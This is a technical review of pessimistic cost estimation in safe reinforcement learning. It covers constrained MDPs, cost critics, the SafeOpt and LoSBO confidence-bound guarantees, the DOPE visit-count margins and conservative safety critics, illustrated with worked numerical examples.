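# Pessimistic cost estimates in deep safe reinforcement learning without calibration guarantees

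## Background: cost limits, cost critics and pessimism

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep its cost, a measure of damage such as the number of collisions, below a limit that a human designer sets. During trial and error, the agent may find out that an action is harmful by taking it, so many methods assume that an action's cost will be higher than their best estimate. Researchers call this pessimism, and the protection it gives depends on how the method chooses the amount it adds to the estimate.

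In the simplest settings, the extra amount added to the cost estimate comes from a proof. SafeOpt, a method for bandit problems (where each action is a single trial that does not affect later ones), uses a confidence bound, a limit computed from data that the true value stays within with a stated probability. Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces tables and simple formulas with neural networks, still adds an extra amount, but usually without a proof to support it.

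### A reward to maximize and a cost to limit

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ (for a robot, its sensor readings), takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate signal, the cost $c$, which marks harm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei present Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By default, the cost in these tasks is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise.

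A designer could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and the fares are high enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a cost limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

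The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $J_C$ is the policy's expected cumulative cost, $J_R$ is its expected cumulative reward, and $d$ is the budget. Both sums multiply a term $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from this formulation.

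Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. They summed costs without discounting, whereas the learned estimates described below are usually discounted sums. A policy that is unsafe at a constant rate of 2.5% of steps has an undiscounted cost of 25 per episode, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ its discounted cost is only about 2.5. Comparing that discounted cost with the undiscounted budget of 25 would make the policy seem ten times safer than it is.

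Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a limit on expected cost also treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. Thirty-nine harmless episodes and one in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe average exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode. Stricter formulations exist, such as a cap on the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, but a limit on expected cost remains the usual choice.

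A cost budget can apply only to the finished policy or also to the policies run during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) requires every policy that the agent runs during training to stay within the budget.

### Learning the cost value by bootstrapping

To keep within a budget, an agent needs an estimate of the harm that an action will lead to later on. The cost value supplies the target for that estimate:

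$$Q_C^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

It is the expected cumulative cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. A cost critic is a neural network $\hat{Q}_C$ that takes a state and an action and returns an estimate of this number. Suppose that the budget is 25 and that for some action the critic returns 20, while the true value is 30. (All three figures use the same discounting.)

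One way to train the critic is to wait until an episode ends and add up the costs. Most deep methods bootstrap instead, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as updating estimates from other learned estimates without waiting for the complete sum. This is possible because the cost value of an action equals the immediate cost plus the discounted cost value of whatever the policy does next. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly the following procedure.

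1. The agent acts, and the program stores the transition $(s, a, r, c, s')$ in a replay buffer.
2. The program draws a random batch of old transitions from the buffer.
3. For each one it samples an action $a'$ from the current policy in state $s'$ and computes a target, $y = c + \gamma\,\hat{Q}_C^-(s', a')$. The minus sign marks the target network, a copy of the critic that changes slowly and so keeps the targets steady.
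4. It adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared error $(\hat{Q}_C(s,a) - y)^2$.
5. It moves the target network a small way towards the critic.

If a transition has an observed cost of 1 and the critic predicts 19.2 for the next state, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 19.2 \approx 20$, of which only the 1 is observed. If the true value is 30, the prediction for the next state must be about ten too low. Nearly all of that error enters the target and then spreads to the estimates for earlier states. A small error in step 4 is therefore weak evidence that 20 is right. It mostly shows that the critic's estimate is consistent with its own prediction one step later, and that prediction may be for an action nobody has tried in that state.

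*Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay* (2023) describes the replay buffer as a first-in-first-out queue, in which new transitions replace the oldest ones. Reusing old data reduces the dangerous interaction the agent needs, but it makes the learning off-policy, because earlier policies collected much of the critic's training data.

The mismatch can push estimates either way. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, warn that data from a poor early policy can make a cautious action look dangerous because reckless actions followed it, and they train their critic on a smaller buffer of recent episodes. Wu and colleagues found that their plain off-policy baseline severely underestimated cost, partly because policy training favors actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate.

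Srinivasan and colleagues work with a special case, the safety critic, for which the cost marks a failure that ends the episode. Let $I(s)$ be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Their critic learns

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

a discounted probability of future failure. The bootstrapping is the same, but the natural limit is now a tolerated risk, say 5%, in place of a budget of 25.

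### The critic as a penalty and as a filter

A cost critic can influence the agent during training or at the moment of action. The training route rewrites the constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The policy update raises estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times estimated cost. The multiplier update is

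$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\hat{J}_C$ is the current cost estimate, which Wu and colleagues obtain by averaging critic predictions over a batch. Whenever the estimate exceeds the budget the weight on cost goes up, and otherwise it comes down. This is the adjustable fine from the car example.

Ray and colleagues added a multiplier to PPO, a common training algorithm that learns only from the current policy's own data. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, this cut the average budget violation to under 3% of plain PPO's, though it also cut the average reward to 24% of plain PPO's.

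A replay buffer makes the multiplier more fragile. In the running example, the estimated cost is 20 and the budget is 25, so $20 - 25 = -5$ and the multiplier falls. It should have risen, because the true cost is 30. Wu and colleagues stress that a reward critic can be far off and still be useful as long as it ranks actions correctly, whereas the multiplier update compares the cost estimate itself with a fixed number. An error that moves the estimate to the other side of the budget therefore reverses the direction of the update.

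A filter screens a policy's actions without changing the policy. Srinivasan and colleagues sample several candidate actions, discard those whose predicted failure probability is above a threshold, and choose among the rest. If none remain, the agent takes the least risky candidate. Conservative Safety Critics, a related method, trains the critic used in such a filter to overestimate risk. Wendl and colleagues screen for cumulative cost by adding the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come. When the sum reaches the budget, the agent switches to a known cautious policy. A filter of this type that used the plain estimate of 20 would allow the example action on the first step.

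Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their filter keeps every policy met in later training below the risk threshold, but their first assumption is that the critic equals the true failure probability. They state that they make their assumptions only for the analysis, not in the experiments. With the filter, a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to run faster, roughly a third as often as without it. This is good evidence that an inexact critic can reduce harm, but it does not support the particular threshold in the theorem.

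### Best guess plus margin

A pessimistic cost estimate adds a margin $m$ to the critic's output:

$$\bar{Q}_C(s,a) = \hat{Q}_C(s,a) + m(s,a), \qquad m(s,a) \ge 0.$$

Methods set the margin $m$ in different ways. Wu and colleagues train several critics and set $m$ to a constant $k$ times the standard deviation of their predictions. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four critics' predictions and calls this a heuristic.

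Pessimism makes sense because overestimating and underestimating cost have different consequences. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) notes that in high-cost regions, an overestimate discourages unsafe exploration, while an underestimate can lead the agent further into them. The drawback of pessimism is lost reward. With a margin of 3, an action whose true and estimated costs are both 24 gets a pessimistic estimate of 27, so the agent avoids it even though its true cost is within the budget.

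With the same margin, the example action's estimated cost is 23. That is still under the limit of 25, so the multiplier still falls and the filter still allows the action, although its true cost is 30. A margin above 5 would have reversed both decisions, but only a margin of at least 10 would have made the estimate an upper bound on the true cost. With a margin of 6, for example, the estimate is 26, and the agent correctly avoids the action even though the estimate is still too low. An experiment in which a pessimistic agent stays within its budget therefore does not establish that its estimates lie above the true costs, because they may only have been high enough for the decisions that came up.

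### What the margin has to cover

Whether 3 is a sensible margin depends on what kind of uncertainty it measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the usual division with two questions that have the same possible answers:

- *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the outcome itself. Will a tossed coin land heads or tails? More data about the coin will not settle the next toss.
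- *Epistemic uncertainty* is lack of knowledge. Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? A dictionary settles it.

In the running example, the true mean cost is 30, but single episodes might have costs anywhere from 0 to 90. That spread is aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing whether the mean is 20 or 30 is epistemic uncertainty, and since the budget limits the mean, this is the error the margin has to cover. Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute epistemic uncertainty both to having too little data to find the best model of the chosen type and to choosing a type that cannot represent the truth.

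Some epistemic uncertainty remains however much data comes from the same source, and only data from elsewhere removes it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes this point to qualify the common textbook description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. The distinction matters in safe exploration because an agent that always avoids a corridor can keep collecting data without learning what the corridor costs.

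*Coverage* is the fraction of cases in which the true value lies within the stated bound. If a critic gives upper bounds for 100 state-action pairs and the true cost is at or below the bound in 80 of them, coverage is 80%. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual coverage. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) describes this as a 90% interval containing the outcome about 90% of the time. If the stated confidence for those 100 bounds were 90%, the critic would be overconfident. High coverage alone is easy to achieve with loose bounds. In a 1,000-step episode with costs of 0 or 1, an upper bound of 1,000 is always correct, but it rules out every action under any cost limit below 1,000.

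Checking coverage is harder for cost critics than for weather forecasts, because nobody observes an expected cost directly. Wu and colleagues approximated it by running the current policy for 100 episodes and averaging the discounted costs. This is easy in a simulator, but a real machine would actually incur those costs during the episodes.

Average coverage can also mislead. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish coverage averaged over all inputs from coverage at each input, and observe that a patient cares how reliable a test is in her own case. Bounds that hold for 95 of 100 state-action pairs may fail at the five beside the hazard. Safety proofs tend to need a stronger guarantee than coverage at each input. Wendl and colleagues call a model of the environment well-calibrated only if, with high probability, its error bounds hold for every state and action at once.

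A confidence bound with a valid proof limits how often the error exceeds the margin. Under the bound's assumptions, a margin of 3 around an estimate that is wrong by 10 is a rare event with a known maximum probability. A margin from a training penalty, from the disagreement of several networks or from a learned distribution of costs is used in the same place in the formula, but without a built-in limit of this kind. This leaves the question of what such a margin does guarantee.

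## What a bandit safety guarantee assumes

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* for problems such as choosing electrode settings to stimulate an injured spinal cord, where the aim is to find the best setting without trying painful ones. In each round $t$, the agent picks an input $x$ from a finite set and receives a noisy measurement of an unknown function $f$ at $x$. An input is safe if $f(x) \ge h$, where $h$ is a threshold the designer sets. High values of $f$ are good, so the pessimistic estimate is a lower bound on $f$. For a cost, low values are good, so the agent compares an upper bound with a budget.

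### From a confidence bound to safe exploration

The argument has five steps:

1. The function $f$ belongs to a known class, and its norm, a measure of how large and how wiggly it is, has a known limit $B$.
2. The measurement noise averages zero whatever happened in earlier rounds, and its size has a known limit.
3. Given both, one can compute a band that contains $f$ at every input and in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
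4. The designer supplies a starting set $S_0$ of inputs that are safe.
5. Beyond $S_0$, the agent tries an input only if the band guarantees a value of at least $h$ there.

If the band does contain $f$ everywhere, every input the agent tries is safe. The whole run is therefore free of unsafe trials with probability at least $1-\delta$. This last inference is trivial, and the difficulty lies in the band itself:

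$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } t \ge 1.$$

The best guess $\mu_t(x)$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ come from Gaussian process regression, a method that fits a smooth curve to noisy data and attaches an uncertainty to every point on it. The product $\beta_t\sigma_t(x)$ is the margin. The method relies on a kernel $k(x,x')$, a formula for how closely the values of $f$ at two inputs should resemble each other. In the usual choice it equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. The uncertainty is

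$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I_t)^{-1} k_t(x),$$

where $k_t(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the inputs tried so far, $K_t$ is the table of kernel values among those inputs, $I_t$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed in the fit. The measurements themselves do not appear. With a fixed kernel, $\sigma_t$ depends only on where the agent has looked, so a surprising result does not widen the band.

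The multiplier $\beta_t$ turns this standard deviation into a valid bound. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, take a version from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori that a computer can evaluate directly:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}} \sqrt{2 \ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\big(I_t + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\big)\Big)}.$$

The first term accounts for how $f$ might vary between the measured inputs, and the second accounts for noise. In the second term, $R$ limits the size of the noise, $\delta$ is the failure probability the designer accepts, and the determinant grows as the agent measures at new inputs.

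### What the premises rule out

Each kernel defines a class of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. One can picture its members as sums of bumps that all have the shape of the kernel, $f = \sum_n \alpha_n k(\cdot, x_n)$, with the norm

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_n \sum_m \alpha_n \alpha_m k(x_n, x_m)}.$$

A single bump of height 3 has norm 3, and two bumps of heights 3 and 4 that lie far apart have norm 5. A function that swings sharply within the width of one bump needs large positive and negative weights side by side, so its norm is much larger than its height. Infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements, and some of them drop below $h$ between two inputs the agent has tried. Limiting the norm to $B$ excludes curves whose drops are too deep and narrow. Sui and colleagues note that, with common kernels, every function on a finite set of inputs belongs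 to the class; the demanding part of the assumption is therefore the value of $B$.

The guarantee assumes that the noise has no systematic error. If a sensor reads 0.5 too high every time, more data makes the confidence band narrower around the wrong curve. Bootstrapped cost targets have the same problem.

The band must hold at every input at once because the agent uses it to choose inputs. If each of 1,000 inputs had its own bound, correct with probability 99%, about ten bounds would be wrong on average, and an agent looking for high values above the threshold would tend to choose inputs whose values it overestimates. A band of two standard deviations ($\beta = 2$) gives about 95% coverage only for one input at a time, and only if $f$ is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process. In SafeOpt's setting, $f$ is a fixed unknown function.

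Without a starting set, the agent would have no assurance that its first trial was safe. Newer variants, including *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), also assume one. The starting set also limits what the agent can find. If the best setting lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, the agent never reaches it, so Sui and colleagues prove only that SafeOpt comes close to the best setting it can reach safely.

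SafeOpt expands from the starting set with the help of a Lipschitz constant $L$, a known limit on how fast $f$ can change. Writing $\ell_t(x)$ for the lower edge of the band and $d(x,x')$ for distance, the agent may try $x'$ if some input $x$ that it already counts as safe satisfies

$$\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

With everything else fixed, the multiplier $\beta$ determines how far from $x$ the agent can explore. Suppose $h = 0$, $L = 2$, and the fit at $x$ gives $\mu_t = 1$ and $\sigma_t = 0.2$. With $\beta = 2$, the lower edge is 0.6, and every input within a distance of 0.3 becomes available. With $\beta = 4$, the distance shrinks to 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, the lower edge is $-1$, and no input can be certified from $x$.

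SafeOpt also intersects each round's band with all earlier ones, so the band never widens. This is sound if every band contains the true function. If the band in round 3 excludes the true value at some input, the intersection excludes it in every later round.

### What happens with a fixed multiplier

The original proof used a much larger multiplier than the formula above gives. In the present notation it is $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}$, where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide about $f$. With $B = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$, $t = 10$ and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, this multiplier is about 315, whereas the computable formula with $R = \sqrt{\lambda} = 0.1$ gives at most about 20. Sui and colleagues warned that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably.

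Programmers responded by setting the multiplier $\beta$ to a small constant. Fiedler and colleagues found values of 2, 3 or 4 in published implementations and knew of none that used a valid bound. They infer from the description of Sui and colleagues' experiments that these also used a heuristic. With a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee has the same form but its proof no longer applies, so Fiedler and colleagues measured how often the confidence band fails.

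They generated 100 random functions with norm 10, so a valid multiplier would have been above 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the band with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole function. On average it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation across functions of 3,882. That is close to the largest possible for that mean (about 4,450), so the band must have held almost always for some functions and failed almost always for others. A designer with one unknown function cannot tell which kind it is. The measurements came from between 0 and 1 while the check covered $-2$ to $2$, so the band also had to hold far from the data. This makes the test hard, but it is fair for a method that uses its bounds to move into regions without data.

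A confidence band can fail to contain the true function without causing an unsafe trial, because the failure may occur where the agent never goes or on the side that does not affect safety. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. With $\beta = 2$, an average of 3.95% of runs included an unsafe trial, but on the worst function 2,862 of the 10,000 runs did. The average describes a typical problem, while the worst case tests the theorem's safety guarantee, which covers every function that meets its premises.

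The same experiments tested SafeOpt with the computed multiplier and different values of the norm limit $B$, and LoSBO, an alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. The last column gives the value of the algorithm's final choice of best input, measured from the threshold, as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
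|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

When the theory's assumptions held, including the correct norm, SafeOpt had no unsafe runs, although the chosen $\delta$ allowed 1%. However, almost a third of the runs never started, and doubling the limit on the norm as a precaution raised this to two thirds. Violations returned when the limit was too low, even though the program used the valid formula. When Fiedler and colleagues fitted a kernel with bumps four times too wide, unsafe trials also reappeared despite the correct norm.

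### Replacing the unknown norm

Even with a computable formula for $\beta_t$, someone still has to supply the norm bound $B$. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper limit. Several of these descriptions give lower limits, which are of no use for safety, and require exact values of the function. $B$ can't be found by trial and error either, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial. Some later methods still take a known norm limit as an input, including the one in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025).

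LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, removes the norm from the safety rule. After measuring $y$ at $x$, the agent may try $x'$ if

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. The true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$, and moving to $x'$ can lower it by at most $L$ times the distance, so $x'$ is safe. With $y = 1$, $E = 0.2$, $L = 2$ and $h = 0$, the agent may move up to 0.4 away. If $E$, $L$ and the starting set are right, this holds with certainty. The Gaussian process still decides which safe input to try next, but a wrong kernel or a careless $\beta$ can now only waste trials. Fiedler and colleagues give up something in exchange: SafeOpt's proof that the agent eventually finds a near-optimal reachable input no longer applies.

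This is progress only if a designer can know $L$ more reliably than $B$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can, because $L$ is a maximum rate of change, which they can derive from physics or detailed simulations. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) is more reserved and says that finding such a limit is not trivial. The experiments do not settle the matter, because Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ from the true function and added 10%, which no one can do for an unknown function. LoSBO's zero violations are what its proof predicts, so its high final performance is the more informative result. The case for LoSBO is that an engineer can at least discuss whether a machine's response could change faster than $L$, whereas few could say whether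 a norm of 10 is plausible.

Another approach is to keep SafeOpt's band and estimate $B$ from the data, as *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) does. The norm of the fitted curve tends to approach the true norm from below, so using it as the estimate could make $B$ dangerously low. *PACSBO* instead trains a neural network to predict the true norm from the fit so far, and checks the prediction against many random functions that pass through the same measurements. The estimate must be at least the average norm of these functions plus a statistical correction.

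The correction covers only the error from averaging a finite number of random functions. The real $f$ could still be rougher than all of them, so Tokmak and colleagues assume that its norm is at most the expected norm of the random functions.

The follow-up by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, uses the random functions differently. The algorithm sorts their norms, discards some of the largest, and returns the largest remaining norm as its estimate, unless the neural network or an earlier round gave a higher value. With 1,000 random functions and the paper's settings, it can discard between 70 and 80. One theorem limits how often the estimate is too low, and a second extends this to the safety of the whole run. With the same settings, the second theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that a run is safe with a probability of about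 89%. This is much weaker than the 99% safety of SafeOpt with a known norm.

This theorem requires that the norm of $f$ and the norms of the random functions be independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the distribution that $f$ comes from, and that their method in effect places a prior on it. In their test, the estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 functions, well within the allowed rate. But they built those functions, like the random ones, as weighted sums of kernel functions, so the test mostly covers cases in which the assumption is nearly true. The method also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum for 30 rounds without an unsafe trial. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) checks an error bound built from an estimated norm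 against a known function on a fine grid.

In the same study, Tokmak and colleagues improved neural network policies for simulated robots, but the algorithm adjusted only a constant added to each action, at most eight numbers. Each trial ran a complete policy and returned one score, so this is still a bandit problem. The guarantee does not cover the network's weights or its estimates in individual states.

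### Visit counts in small sequential problems

In problems with few states, the guarantee holds even when an action changes what the agent faces next. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) show this in *DOPE*, an algorithm for constrained decision problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and the budget $d$ limits the expected undiscounted total cost per episode. The agent knows neither the costs nor the transition probabilities $P$, which give the chance of each next state after each action.

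The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each time step. If that count is $n$, the average observed cost $\hat{c}$ gets the margin

$$R_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(6SAHK/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $K$ is the number of episodes. With three states, two actions, six steps, 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is 0.62 after 100 visits and 0.1 after about 3,840. No kernel or norm is involved. Each combination of state, action and time step has its own average, so the proof needs no assumption about how quickly costs change from one state to another. The product inside the logarithm makes the bounds hold for all combinations and all episodes at once, which is the third step in SafeOpt's argument.

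Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a valid bound on the cost of each step is not enough. The agent plans with estimated transition probabilities. If these understate the chance of reaching a high-cost state, a policy can exceed the budget even when every cost estimate is too high. Bura and colleagues therefore add a second margin $U$, which is proportional to $H$ times the total uncertainty about the next state. The factor $H$ appears because the remaining cost is at most $H$. With $H = 30$, misjudging the probability of one next state by 0.01 changes the expected cost by at most 0.3.

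Let $J(\pi; c, P)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under step costs $c$ and transitions $P$, and let $\tilde{P}$ be the transition model that the agent uses for planning. If all the bounds hold, then

$$J(\pi; c, P) \;\le\; J(\pi; c, \tilde{P}) + J(\pi; U, \tilde{P}) \;\le\; J(\pi; \hat{c} + R_n + U, \tilde{P}) \;\le\; d.$$

The first inequality holds because $U$ covers the effect of wrong transitions, and the second because $R_n$ covers the error in the costs. The agent enforces the last inequality by choosing only policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. Among the transition models that fit the data, it can plan with the one that predicts the highest reward, because $U$ is large enough to offset that optimism.

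The designer must supply a known safe baseline policy in place of the starting set, along with its expected cost $d_b$, which must be below the budget $d$. The agent runs this policy until the margins have shrunk enough for the planning problem to have a solution. This takes $S^2AH^4/(d-d_b)^2$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a test problem with three states, two actions, six steps, a budget of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6, the expression comes to about 4,000. Since $d - d_b$ cannot exceed $H$, the expression is at least a million times $S^2A$ for episodes of 1,000 steps.

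Bura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - 5\delta$, every policy their algorithm DOPE runs stays within the budget. Yu and colleagues found a small gap in the proof. The argument that planning stays possible assumes DOPE's transition margin never grows, but it can grow from one episode to the next. A slightly larger margin closes the gap. Yu and colleagues' own algorithm, DOPE+, uses a tighter margin that scales with $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$, so it gives up less reward.

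In simulations with 20 runs per problem, DOPE never exceeded the budget, while an algorithm that explored optimistically without pessimistic cost estimates exceeded it substantially. Yu and colleagues saw no violations from either DOPE or DOPE+ in 200,000 episodes of a three-state problem. Both studies count violations by expected cost, so individual episodes may still have exceeded the budget.

The argument therefore still holds with delayed consequences and unknown transitions, but it requires repeated visits to the same states. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never encounters exactly the same state twice, so nearly all its visit counts stay at 0 or 1 and the margins never shrink. The agent has to generalize from similar states to learn about a new one, and a bound on the result again requires an assumption about how states relate.

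*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) guarantees zero violations when costs and transitions are linear in known features and a safe policy is available at the start. The proof in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on cost and transition bounds that hold jointly with high probability. But a neural cost critic's features change during training, and its target function has no known norm bound. Deep methods that keep the form $\mu + \beta\sigma$ must therefore get $\sigma$ from another source, such as ensemble disagreement, and they usually set $\beta$ by hand.

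## Critics trained to overestimate cost

A neural network can produce a pessimistic cost estimate without using $\sigma$. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the critic's training loss that pushes up the estimated cost of the actions the agent currently favors. This term determines the margin of overestimation, and the method does not measure how much data the agent has about an action.

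Bharadhwaj and colleagues train a safety critic to estimate a policy's expected total cost, which here is the probability that the policy fails during an episode. The designer sets a limit $\chi$ on this probability, for example 0.03. Unlike SafeOpt and DOPE, the method needs no safe starting point and no limit on the norm of a function. It learns from the failure signal alone, so they accept that the agent must fail a few times during training.

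### The reversed loss

The extra term comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed data set without further trials. The danger there is that the critic overrates the reward of actions missing from the data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore trains the critic to give lower reward values to actions that the policy prefers and higher ones to actions in the data. For a cost, the cautious error is in the other direction, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign:

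$$\min_{Q}\ \ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \mathcal{B}Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

averaged over the states in the replay buffer. Here $\pi$ is the current policy, and $\beta$ is the data-collecting policy, meaning the mix of actions in the buffer (not the multiplier that had this letter in the bandit bounds). $\mathcal{B}Q$ is the bootstrapped target, and the squared error is the ordinary critic loss. The term in front of it becomes smaller when the critic assigns higher costs to the current policy's actions and lower costs to the actions in the buffer. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly this counts.

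To see what the term does to each estimate, suppose the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a given state, the entry for action $a$ contributes

$$\alpha\,(\beta - \pi)\,Q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,(Q - \mathcal{B}Q)^2,$$

where $\beta$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of that action. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $\alpha(\beta - \pi) + \beta(Q - \mathcal{B}Q) = 0$, which gives

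$$Q = \mathcal{B}Q + \alpha\Big(\frac{\pi}{\beta} - 1\Big).$$

The estimate ends up above its target if the current policy chooses the action more often than it appears in the buffer, and below if less often.

Suppose a state has two actions that appear equally often in the buffer, $\beta = (0.5, 0.5)$, but the policy now prefers the first, $\pi = (0.9, 0.1)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the shifts are $0.9/0.5 - 1 = +0.8$ and $0.1/0.5 - 1 = -0.8$. Their average under the current policy is $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = +0.64$. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this average in the original method as the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence between the two policies, $\sum_a (\pi - \beta)^2/\beta$. The divergence is zero if the policies agree and positive otherwise, so in a table with exact targets, the loss never lowers the average estimate under the current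 policy.

This guarantees nothing about the estimates for individual actions. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, and the targets are the true failure probabilities, 0.10 for the first action and 0.15 for the second. The shifts are now $+0.08$ and $-0.08$, so the critic returns 0.18 and 0.07. The average under the policy rises from 0.105 to 0.169, as intended, but the estimate for the second action is less than half its true risk, and the more dangerous action now has the lower estimate.

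With bootstrapping, the target already contains the shifts from later states. If every state had the same mismatch, and $\gamma = 0.99$, an average shift of 0.064 per step could accumulate to 6.4. Both actions' estimates would then be far too high. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the critic's output at 1, so both estimates could reach the cap and no longer distinguish the actions. Where later states add little shift, for instance because the policy has not changed there, the second action's estimate stays below its true risk.

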